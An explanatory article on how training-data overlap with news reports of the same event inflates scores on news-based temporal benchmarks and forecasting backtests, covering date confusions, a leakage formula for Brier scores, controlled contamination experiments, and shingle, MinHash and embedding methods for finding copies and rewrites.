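# Overlap between training data and news-based temporal benchmarks: how reports of the same event leak answers

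## How one news event ends up in both training data and test questions

A news-based temporal benchmark tests a language model on events described in dated news articles. Researchers build these benchmarks because news keeps appearing after a model's training text ends. They reason that the model cannot have memorized an article published after that date, so a good score must reflect some real ability, such as searching or forecasting.

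An *event* is one thing that happened, such as an appointment or a court ruling, however many articles cover it. A *report* is one article that describes an event. A big event gets dozens of reports within a day or two, so a model's training data may lack the report a tester picked for a question but include many others that contain the same answer.

### Where a model's news comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next word or piece of a word (a "token"). The network learns facts, though nobody labels them, because they help it predict the text. After training on many articles about a new central bank governor, for example, it gives the governor's name a high probability after "the bank's new governor,". Post-training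 then turns the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes its recent Claude models this way on its transparency pages and says it also removes duplicates from the data.

Much of the training text comes from web crawls. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and stores copies, and Common Crawl is an organization that publishes such copies for anyone to use. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, pages collected by the company's own crawler, and material from partners, whose deals with OpenAI can cover unpublished archives. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler. Neither company states how much of this material is news, so a tester has little choice but to assume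 that the training data includes reports of any widely covered event.

Common Crawl also runs a separate news archive. Its monthly crawl was poorly suited to developing events, so it built a second crawler that releases files daily (*News Dataset Available*, 2016). In *INFINI-NEWS Corpus*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) extracted 1.36 billion articles from this archive, covering 133,565 web hosts from August 2016 to April 2026. About 120 million of the articles date from 2025, or some 330,000 a day.

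The *training cutoff* is the date when a model's training data end, according to its developer. Anthropic's reference page for developers, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. A single date is a simplification, since a training set combines many collections that end at different times. OpenAI reports that its own crawling for GPT-5.5 ran to December 2025 but that some other data date from as late as February 2026. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5's knowledge is most extensive and reliable through May 2026, while the model's training summary mentions data from as late as July. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a published cutoff as guidance, not a guarantee.

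### What the tests ask

News-based tests come in four main kinds, and each needs the model not to know something already.

**Predicting the text of later articles.** In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019, to measure how well it predicted text from after its training period. A random split of a web crawl, the usual practice, could not measure this because it puts text from the same months in both the training and test sets. They scored the model by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next.

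For comparison, they trained a second model on the same amount of text but included articles from 2018 and 2019, except the test articles. On their larger news collection, the comparison model did better, scoring 18.38 against the older model's 21.33, a gap of 16%. The gap was 6% on another collection, where 6.3% of the comparison model's training text came from the test period, compared with 34.8% in the larger one. Other text from the same months evidently helps considerably, even when every test article is held back. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from reports of the same events and how much came from new names and topics in general.

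In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) ran a similar test on current models, using news and other text that they collected in July 2026. They measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode a text using the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. An article of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that could encode it in 600 bits would score 7.5%, about the same as the best model in their main comparison scored on news. A lower score should reflect greater general skill at predicting language, but having seen the same story elsewhere would also lower the score. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean.

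*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests how well models that can search the web answer questions about recent news. Its questions are based on events in Wikipedia's list of current events. For each event, the researchers search for articles dated from three days before it to eleven days after. This leaves an average of 5.3 reports per event, which together form an *event cluster*. A language model then writes a question that requires more than one of these reports to answer. The score is meant to measure how well a system finds information, which it can do only if the system could not have answered from memory.

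*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) examines whether a model searches when it needs to. Half of its 400 questions depend on a fact specific to one article. All the source articles are dated 17 or 18 November 2025, which was months after the tested models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew, but they could not rule out that earlier text had foreshadowed some of the events.

**Forecasting.** The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. That can take months or years, so researchers mostly run a *backtest*, in which they ask a model to forecast events whose outcomes the researchers already know. The model must answer as of a set date (the *as-of date*), using nothing published later. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built a backtest of 31,510 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from news articles published between 2020 and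 2024. They want the score to show how well a model predicts events from what it has learned, and how that ability fades as its training data age. They took some of the articles from Common Crawl's news archive, so the questions and a model's training text may come from the same crawl.

When a model answers with a probability, a common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

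In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) test how well models label claims about news events as real, fake or ambiguous. They gathered 737 events from November 2025 and 25,064 pieces of evidence, sorted by what was available three days before the headline, on the day, and three days after. In one version of the test, models judge the final truth of a claim. In another, they judge what the evidence supports at that moment, and "ambiguous" is the right label for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims three days before the headline. A model that had learned the outcome in training would do better on the first version but might do worse on the second, where it has to recognize that the evidence is still thin.

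Other tests use whole articles. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examines systems that classify articles as reliable or unreliable. A good score should mean that a system can classify articles that were not in its training data.

### One trade accord, more than a hundred articles

The same study reports that on 1 and 2 October 2018, a single research collection took in more than 100 articles from over 60 sources about one event, the trade accord between the United States, Canada and Mexico. If any one of those articles is held back for a test, about a hundred others remain in the collection. Zhou and colleagues point out that a system that remembers the event from one article could easily label the rest, though they found no sign that the systems of the time did so.

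That collection covered only selected outlets. A web crawl covers far more, and it also picks up reprints, follow-ups and summaries for days afterwards. A model can therefore learn about an event of this size from any report in its training data, even if a particular article is missing. Whether any report got in depends on dates that are easy to mix up.

### Five dates, and an invented example

The table lists five dates, with example values from an invented case. On 3 June, a finance ministry announces that Ana Ruiz will head the country's central bank. Dozens of outlets report it that evening. On 7 June, a weekly magazine prints a long profile of Ruiz, which someone building a benchmark picks as a source.

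| Date | What it marks | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | The day the thing happened | 3 June |
| Publication date | The day an outlet put out a particular report; every report has its own | 3 June for the first reports, 7 June for the profile |
| Crawl date | The day a crawler stored a copy of the page | 4 June for many of the first reports |
| Resolution date | The day the answer to the test question became known | 3 June |
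| Training cutoff | The day after which, according to the developer, the training data stop | 5 June |

A test question can come from an article published after the training cutoff even though the training data contain its answer. For example, a benchmark builder uses a profile published on 7 June to write the question "Whom did the finance ministry choose to run the central bank?" The training data end on 5 June, but they include a report of the appointment that a crawler stored on 4 June. The builder mistakenly treats the question as "after the cutoff" because they check the profile's publication date instead of when the appointment became known.

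The same mistake can spoil a backtest. Suppose the question is "Will Ana Ruiz be named central bank governor by 10 June?", with an as-of date of 2 June. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, count such a question as open to leakage if it resolves between the as-of date and the training cutoff, and as clean if it resolves after the cutoff. This question resolved on 3 June, so it is open to leakage, but a builder who uses the profile's date as the resolution date will wrongly count it as clean. Suppose a well-informed forecaster on 2 June, with three candidates in the running, would have given Ruiz 40%, which scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. A model that has learned the outcome might answer 95% and score 0.0025. Almost all of that advantage comes from leakage, and none from forecasting skill. The part of a measured score that is due to leakage is its *inflation*.

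A model trained on those reports can learn the answer from them, but it will not always do so. For example, it may be unable to recall a minor appointment that two local papers covered. The date check fails either way, because the tester can no longer tell whether a model inferred the answer or recalled it.

Some benchmarks use one date in place of another, sometimes for good reason. Dai and colleagues use an article's publication date as the resolution date for questions generated from it, which they justify by first filtering out articles that do not introduce a new event. The two dates match when an article breaks a story, but if a follow-up article gets past the filter, the resolution date is late by the time between the event and the follow-up.

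The *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* records when the crawler captured each page and, if the page's metadata include it, when the outlet published it. The corpus groups pages into folders by year and month of capture, so the folder for June 2022 may include articles published before that month.

### How this differs from a copied test

The more familiar worry about benchmarks is that the test itself gets into the training data. Someone posts the questions and answers online, a crawler stores the page, and a model later trained on that page memorizes them. Testers guard against this by keeping the questions private or by searching the training text for runs of words that match the test.

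Neither precaution would have prevented the leak in the Ana Ruiz case. The builder wrote the question after 7 June, so no copy of it existed when the training data ended, and the early reports may share no phrases with it except a name and a job title. Zhang and Stadie trace the leak to a common cause, the events that both determine the answer and prompt news coverage. A model can learn the answer from coverage published before the cutoff, even if the question never appears in its training data.

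Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify these problems by the precaution each one defeats. In direct contamination, the test item itself is in the training data, and they say a private test set protects only against this type. In derivative contamination, the training data contain the source from which the builder wrote the question, as they would if they included the magazine profile. The Ana Ruiz case is closest to temporal contamination, in which the training data extend past the event the question asks about. To prevent this, Angulo et al. recommend asking only about matters still unresolved at the cutoff. That rule would have excluded the Ruiz question if the builder had applied it to the 3 June announcement rather than the 7 June profile.

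## How reports of the same event give a model the answer

Even reports that don't state Ana Ruiz's appointment can help a model infer it. *Answer leakage* occurs when the model has learned the outcome itself from reports it should not have seen. *Evidence leakage* occurs when it has learned facts from after the as-of date that point to the outcome without stating it.

The table again uses the question of whether Ruiz will become governor by 10 June, with an as-of date of 2 June. This time the model's training data run to the end of the year, so they could include any of the six reports.

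| Kind of report | In the invented case | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 1 June: a newspaper calls Ruiz the favourite of three candidates | A fair reason to expect Ruiz |
| Late preview | Morning of 3 June: the ministry has invited Ruiz to its press conference | Evidence from after the as-of date |
| Near-copy | 3 June: a regional paper reprints the news agency's story | The answer |
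| Independent report | 3 June: a financial paper publishes its own account | The answer |
| Follow-up or retrospective | December: a review of the year covers the new governor's first months | The answer |
| Report of a consequence | 20 June: Ruiz's university advertises her professorship | Evidence from after the as-of date |

### Near-copies and independent reports

A *near-copy* is a report that repeats another's text with small edits. Dozens of newspapers may run the same agency story, so a model can train on the same sentences many times, which strengthens its memorization of them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Hubble* by training language models in pairs. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages, each inserted between 0 and 256 times.

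Some of the passages were short biographies of invented people. After training on only 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. A news question that repeats several details of a story will therefore probably draw out a memorized answer more easily than one that gives few details.

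The position of a passage in the training run also affected how well the model remembered it. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Models remembered passages inserted only in the last quarter better than passages spread over the whole run. But the order in which a model processes its training text need not follow publication dates, and outside testers rarely know that order.

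Other reports give the same facts in different words. A *rewrite* rewords an earlier report, while an independent report comes from a journalist who did their own reporting and may have chosen other details. A model can still learn a test's answers from reworded text. Wei and colleagues trained another model on varied paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and it could still supply the personal details. With many repetitions and only a name as the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version even did better than the model trained on exact copies.

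*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to news. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write several documents about each, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events. The researchers then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. They left the questions out of this mixture and tested the models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

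Accuracy on four-option versions of the questions rose, and rose more in larger models. Training on the web text alone had no such effect. The gain was about as large when the researchers withheld every news article but kept the other four styles. This is the situation when a benchmark builder holds back one outlet's story but other reports of the event stay in the crawl. Structured fact sheets about the events helped least, even though the model had memorized most of them.

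Not all of the gain came from learning facts about particular events. In one version of the experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left some events out of training, and accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on the others. The models had evidently learned something general about the invented material, such as the kind of answer GPT-4o tends to write. The researchers could not separate this effect from knowledge of the events, so their experiment supports the idea that reports of an event can give a model the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they raise accuracy.

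Rewording sometimes blocks the transfer. In the Hubble experiments, training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not help the model answer the originals. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language understanding, training on items in one format made the model worse at the same items in another. The biographies are a better guide to news reports than these test items are, because both biographies and news reports state who did what.

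### Follow-ups, retrospectives and consequences

Follow-up articles often give the outcome of an event as background. An article about the central bank's July interest-rate decision may call Ruiz "the governor" in its first line without mentioning the appointment. Retrospectives do the same months later. A filter that removes only reports from the week of the event misses all of these articles.

Reports of an event accumulate over time, so training data will usually contain more about an appointment made six months before the training cutoff than about one made in the last week. Zhang and Stadie note that text about outcomes just before the cutoff has had little time to reach a crawler and then a training set.

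A report of a consequence is harder to recognize. The university's advertisement may not mention the central bank, and it is weak evidence alone because Ruiz might have retired or moved abroad. A model would have stronger evidence if it had also learned that a ministry adviser had taken over Ruiz's seat on a bank committee. Neither report states the outcome, but together they could change its forecast considerably.

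Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, define leakage in a way that covers such cases. They split a model's written explanation into single claims and determine when each claim first became public or someone could first have derived it from public knowledge. A claim has leaked if that date falls after the as-of date. They also weight each claim by how much it moves the forecast, which they estimate by rerunning the model with different sets of claims.

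They applied this to 1,942 forecasting questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of three models. The models could not search the web and were only instructed to respect the as-of date. Leaked claims made up 5.2% of the weighted reasoning for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 827 questions that resolved after all three cutoffs, each model's share was 0.6% or less.

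These figures probably understate the problem, because the method examines only a model's written output. A model that learned of Ruiz's appointment in training can answer 95% and justify the number using only facts from May.

### What a forecaster may use

Anything published by the as-of date is fair evidence, however strongly it points to the outcome. A model that gives Ruiz an 80% chance because a newspaper called her the favourite on 1 June is forecasting properly. The article about the press conference invitation is not fair evidence, because it appeared after the as-of date. It cannot contain the outcome, since it appeared before the announcement, but a builder who removes only text from after the event will leave it in.

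Some outcomes are almost settled before they become official. Zhang and Stadie's examples are an election with decisive polls and a lawsuit after closing arguments. If a model learned about the polls from text from before its training cutoff, and the question resolves after the cutoff, they count that knowledge as *recency*, meaning legitimate knowledge that is fuller for times near the cutoff and goes stale afterwards. A confident, correct forecast therefore doesn't prove leakage.

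### One cause for the outcome and the coverage

All the routes by which answers leak have the same structure, which Zhang and Stadie set out as a causal diagram. They divide the training text at the as-of date. An honest forecaster could have read everything written before that date. They call the text written between it and the training cutoff "bridge data". Events after the as-of date decide the outcome and also lead people to write the bridge data, so a model trained on that data can learn the outcome without seeing the test question.

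They define leakage by comparing two models that are identical except that one, the clean model, never trained on the bridge data. Removing one article from the training data does not produce the clean model, because the rest of the bridge data remains.

The account can also be used to estimate how much later reports could improve a score. Suppose an ideal forecaster, whose probabilities are exactly right on average, gives Ruiz a 40% chance. Later reports would move that to 100% if she got the job and to 0% if she did not, so the expected reduction in Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. For a candidate at 95%, the expected reduction is only about 0.05. Zhang and Stadie prove that, in general, an ideal forecaster's expected inflation equals the variance of the revision that the bridge data would cause. They also show that forecast changes unrelated to the outcome cannot improve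 the score on average.

### What partial recall is worth

Real models recall imperfectly, so Zhang and Stadie treat a contaminated forecast as a blend of an honest forecast and the outcome:

P = (1 − w) · P_honest + w · Y

P is the probability the model gives, and P_honest is the probability it would have given using only legitimate knowledge. Y is the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as for the Brier score. The weight w runs from 0, when nothing leaked, to 1, when the model repeats the outcome.

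Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(P_honest − Y), so the blend's distance from the outcome is 1 − w times the honest forecast's. Squaring gives a Brier score of (1 − w)² · b₀, where b₀ = (P_honest − Y)² is the honest score. The reduction in Brier score is therefore b₀ − (1 − w)² · b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

If a model would forecast 0.3 without recalling the outcome, and the event did happen, then b₀ = (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. When recall gets half the weight (w = 0.5), the forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.1225.

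| w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Half recall saves the same percentage of b₀ on every question, so it saves less when b₀ is small. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, b₀ would be 0.01 and half recall would save only 0.0075. Under these assumptions, leakage raises a score mainly through questions that the model would otherwise have got badly wrong, so an average contamination rate over the whole test can be a misleading guide to its effect.

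Partial recall is rewarded disproportionately because the error is squared. Many news tests mark answers only as right or wrong, so the gain is proportional to recall. If a model would get 30% of answers right without memorization and reproduces a memorized answer half of the time, its success rate rises to 65%, which is half of the possible improvement, compared with three quarters under squared error.

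Complete answer leakage corresponds to w = 1, and evidence leakage to values between 0 and 1. But a value between 0 and 1 doesn't prove evidence leakage, because the model may have partly memorized a report that stated the answer. Zhang and Stadie suggest treating w as the product of three factors: whether the model absorbed the fact, whether it can use the fact when asked, and whether the fact was the answer or only a clue. Scores alone are not enough to separate these factors.

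The formula also assumes that leaked text always helps. An early report that named the wrong candidate would move the forecast away from the outcome, which no value of w between 0 and 1 can describe.

### Planting the answers on purpose

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie created a known amount of leakage. They further trained two copies ("twins") of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of filler text, mixed with generated documents about real forecasting questions. The treatment twin's documents stated the outcomes, while the control twin got versions with the outcomes removed, matched by source, topic and length.

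The questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and all had resolved before the researchers' artificial cutoff in April 2026. The researchers dropped those that the original model already answered confidently and correctly, which left 988. They then randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents that stated its outcome, written in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries and analyst notes. As a check, a second language model had to be able to answer the question from the treatment version of the documents but not from the control version.

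With no planted documents, the twins' Brier scores differed by −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. One document improved the treatment twin's score by about 0.01 relative to the control twin's, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. For scale, answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. With 64 documents, the treatment twin's probabilities were on average 0.139 closer to the outcomes than the control twin's.

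The control twin also beat the original model on these topics, by 0.036, although none of its documents gave an outcome. Zhang and Stadie attribute this gain to recency. Both twins had the same background, so the difference between them measures only what the stated outcomes added.

The outcome was "no" in 83% of the planted documents, and as a side effect the treatment twin became about 9 percentage points more inclined to answer "no", even on questions without documents. This worsened its score by 0.028 on questions that resolved after the artificial cutoff, where "yes" was more common.

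The researchers then sorted the questions into fifths by the control twin's error. With 64 documents per question, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. To compare this with the formula, they estimated w separately, from how far the treatment twin's probabilities had moved. The estimates were 0.24, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.42 for the four doses, so recall stayed below one half even with 64 documents that stated the answer.

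The formula's prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval in four of the five groups at 16 documents and in three at 64. The biggest miss was in the hardest fifth, where the formula predicted more inflation than the twins showed. The formula used one value of w for all questions, but recall was weaker on hard ones. Solving for w with the 64-document results gives about 0.5 in the easier groups and 0.16 in the hardest.

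The gains may be concentrated on hard questions partly because of how those questions were chosen. The gain is the control twin's error minus the treatment twin's, so choosing questions with a large control error tends to select large gains. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions by how uncertain human forecasters had been beforehand, which does not depend on the outcome. For the least, middle and most uncertain thirds, the gains with 64 documents were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053, while the formula had predicted 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127.

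They regard this as consistent with their main result because the two lower thirds fit it. But with the questions sorted this way, the gain did not grow with difficulty. Leakage helped most on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, and a tester could not have found them in advance by looking for uncertain ones.

The experiment covers one base model. The researchers planted the documents after pre-training and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A commercial model's training data mixes news reports with trillions of other tokens, so the twins show that the mechanism works but not how much a given number of reports inflates scores.

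### Repeated copies in pre-training

The Hubble models can fill part of that gap because Wei and colleagues inserted passages, including questions and answers from existing benchmarks, during pre-training. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the published results for the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They compared the model trained on the inserted items with its counterpart trained without them, averaging over four tests and correcting for a small difference between the two on items that neither was trained on.

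Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for items inserted once, 7.5 for those inserted four times, 20.7 at 16 copies, 38.0 at 64 and 40.3 at 256. The clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5.1 points between these groups of items, so differences in difficulty could explain much of the gain at one or four copies, but they cannot explain the gains at 16 or more.

These were copies of the test items, with no dates attached, so the result applies most directly to near-copies. The counts also do not transfer to other models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies produced weaker memorization when the training set grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. They put the training set of Meta's Llama 3, a commercial model, at 15 trillion tokens. But they also found that larger models memorize from fewer copies, and nobody outside the developer can work out how these opposing effects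 balance in a particular commercial model.

### Same meaning or merely the same topic

If rewording a report does little to prevent a leak, benchmark builders also need to know whether text on a similar topic can leak answers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares such text with "semantic duplicates", training items that have the same underlying content as a test item but different wording. The paper uses reasoning and coding tests rather than news.

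Researchers made reworded duplicates of half the 250 items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. An open model, Olmo 3, scored 66% before training on these duplicates and 86% to 88% afterwards, about the same as after training on exact copies. When it was trained instead on the existing text most similar to the test items, according to an automatic measure, it scored 65% or 69%, depending on which collection the text came from.

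That contrast is less decisive than it looks, because the experiment did not test text that was very similar to MuSR without duplicating it. The most similar text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 is the closest possible match between the numerical representations of two texts. The results also varied by test. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates barely helped, and one way of making them reduced accuracy by almost nine points. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, reworded duplicates raised accuracy on the duplicated half by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for exact copies.

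The most important difference from news is that Olmo 3 learned how to handle the kind of problem in MuSR. Its accuracy rose just as much on the half of the test without duplicates as on the half with them. Worked solutions that a stronger model had written for the training items helped it do so. News has no equivalent, because learning that Ruiz got one job does not reveal who got another.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four reworded duplicates of each item in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than models trained without duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. The difference between the two gains, about 3 to 6 points, is a rough estimate of the effect of seeing duplicates of particular items, which is the closest counterpart to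 learning the outcome of a particular event.

The study therefore supports grouping reports by what they describe instead of by shared wording, but its 20-point gain is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a news test. It also doesn't show that all non-duplicates are safe. The advertisement for Ruiz's professorship gives away the answer even though it resembles neither the question nor the first reports. An article about another country's central bank is similar text but reveals nothing about her.

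## Finding copies and other reports of the same event

A benchmark builder has to find all the reports of Ruiz's appointment before handling them together. The builder can search the benchmark for source articles that cover the same event, and search a training corpus to see whether a model could have learned the answer. Near-copies are easy to find because they share long runs of words, but rewrites and independent reports are much harder.

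### Measuring shared wording

The usual method compares *shingles*, the overlapping runs of a fixed number of words in a text. Broder defined two shingle-based measures in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. One, now usually called *Jaccard similarity*, is the number of distinct shingles that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either.

Suppose a news agency's headline is "Finance ministry names Ana Ruiz as central bank governor" and a regional paper prints "Finance ministry names Ana Ruiz as new central bank governor". The first headline has seven three-word shingles and the second has eight. They share five: the first four and "central bank governor". Together they have 7 + 8 − 5 = 10 distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/10 = 0.5. One extra word lowers the similarity this much only because the texts are so short. A third paper's headline, "Ana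 Ruiz will head the central bank, finance ministry announces", shares no three-word shingle with the agency's, so their similarity is 0 even though both report the same news.

The second measure, *containment*, is the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other. If a magazine profile with 1,000 distinct shingles reprints an agency brief that has 100, the brief's containment in the profile is 100/100 = 1, but the Jaccard similarity is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Containment is the better measure when a short report may be reprinted within a longer one.

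Checking what share of a document's shingles occur anywhere in the training text can also catch copies that fall just short of a Jaccard threshold. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) removed near-copies with a similarity of 0.8 or more from a collection of Polish periodicals and books from 1800 to 1918, then ran this check on the held-out documents. The share was at least 90% for 51 of 2,944 documents. Some of these were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice, and their similarity was about 0.75, just below the threshold.

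Comparing every pair of texts is impractical in a large collection, since 200,000 articles form about 20 billion pairs. *MinHash* replaces each text with a short list of numbers, one from each of several hash functions. A hash function assigns each shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for that shingle, and the smallest number in each text goes on its list. Every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two lists match at that position only if that shingle occurs in both texts. The probability of a match therefore equals the texts' Jaccard similarity. With 64 hash functions, the lists for the first two headlines above would match at about 32 positions.

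*Locality-sensitive hashing* then reduces the number of pairs to compare. The program cuts each list into bands and compares only texts that share at least one identical band. Kocur used eight bands of eight numbers, so the probability of comparing a pair with similarity s is 1 − (1 − s⁸)⁸, which is 99% at a similarity of 0.9 and 77% at 0.8, but only 13% at 0.6. A builder who lowers the similarity threshold therefore has to change the bands too.

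### How much news is copied

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) applied these methods to 200,000 English articles drawn at random from Common Crawl's news archive for 2017 to 2019. They compared five-word shingles from the first 2,000 characters of each article and linked articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6.

They linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. The linked articles formed 12,243 chains, of which 7,550 covered two outlets and 165 covered between 11 and 50. The true share of copied articles must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' copies were outside it. Changing the settings made little difference. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the share from 19.9% to 17.4%, and comparing full texts gave 19.4%.

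To find out why the texts matched, the researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belong to one media group that shares content | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same column or other non-agency content | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
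| Error: the pages shared only standard text, such as a login notice or a report template | 27 |

The detector was right about 123 pairs, a precision of 82%. When the researchers deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles before running the detector, precision rose to 97%, but the detector missed seven of the real copies. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the researchers independently checked 100 pairs, including 30 that the detector had not linked, and agreed every time on whether the pair involved copying or shared sourcing.

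More than half of the real copies had a main label other than "agency copy", so a builder who looks only for agency credits could miss many of them.

If article A resembles B and B resembles C, a chain can connect A and C even when they are not copies of each other. This was rare for near-copies. In chains of three or more, 98% of articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

### What text matching misses

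Metales and colleagues also tested how many copies the detector would miss. They edited 200 articles as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The detector linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. They then had the language model phi4 rewrite the same articles as a different newspaper would report the story, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of the 200 rewrites, whose median similarity to the originals was 0.04. It also linked none of the rewrites by two other models.

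Journalists' own rewriting can escape detection too. For a later test, the researchers collected 250 pairs of real articles with similar titles, shared names and dates at most a day apart, but with a Jaccard similarity below 0.2. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs separately and agreed on 225. In 63 of these, both articles were based on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release. A threshold of 0.6 would have missed all 63. The researchers chose only pairs with low similarity, so the test does not show how common such rewriting is.

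Reprints of the same article can share little text. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had assistants group all the front-page articles in a large set of US newspapers from four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. Articles from the same original had an average Jaccard similarity of only 23%, measured on five-word sequences, and 19% of the pairs shared no run of ten words. The similarity was low partly because editors had shortened many of the stories and partly because of errors in converting the scanned pages to text. Articles published on the web don't have these scanning errors.

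Silcock and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize such copies. They compared the groups found by the network and by hashing with the hand-made groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The network scored 91.5, compared with 73.7 for hashing. Of about 13 million web news articles from the RealNews collection, the network placed 902,019 in groups of copies, while hashing with a strict threshold placed 81,994.

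In a sample of 50 groups that only the network found, 20% were wrong by the researchers' definition, often because one article was an updated version of the other. But a benchmark builder would want to catch those updates, since they usually repeat the outcome.

Developers also use text matching to clean training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13.63% of the training articles in RealNews were near-duplicates, and that 14.35% of its validation articles had a near-duplicate in the training set. RealNews's creators had already tried to remove duplicates by comparing the first 100 characters of each article. That check misses copies that open differently. In another news collection, Lee and colleagues found two stories that were identical except that one opened with the agency's name and the other with the place.

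These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers commonly remove near-duplicates before training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. But deduplication usually keeps one copy of each text, along with the rewrites and independent reports the matching missed. It therefore leaves fewer reports of Ruiz's appointment in the training data but doesn't remove them all.

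### Rewrites, independent reports and different events

A builder needs a method that groups rewrites and independent reports with the original but leaves out different events on the same topic.

**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and programs usually compare them by cosine similarity. Metales and colleagues tested several embedding models and found median similarities to the original of 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for confirmed independent reports. These close scores made it harder to tell the two apart, which was their aim, but they are useful for finding leaks because both kinds of report can state the answer.

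Embeddings are less good at excluding reports of different events. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) notes that reports of a sports event in Paris and another in Berlin may be very similar, while articles about one presidential election can differ widely because they take different points of view. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) used embeddings to sort news articles about companies into 22,147 clusters. About a third of the clusters mixed articles from searches for different companies, and roughly one in seven mixed topics. Limiting each cluster to one company, one set of topic keywords and a single year increased the number of clusters to 51,978.

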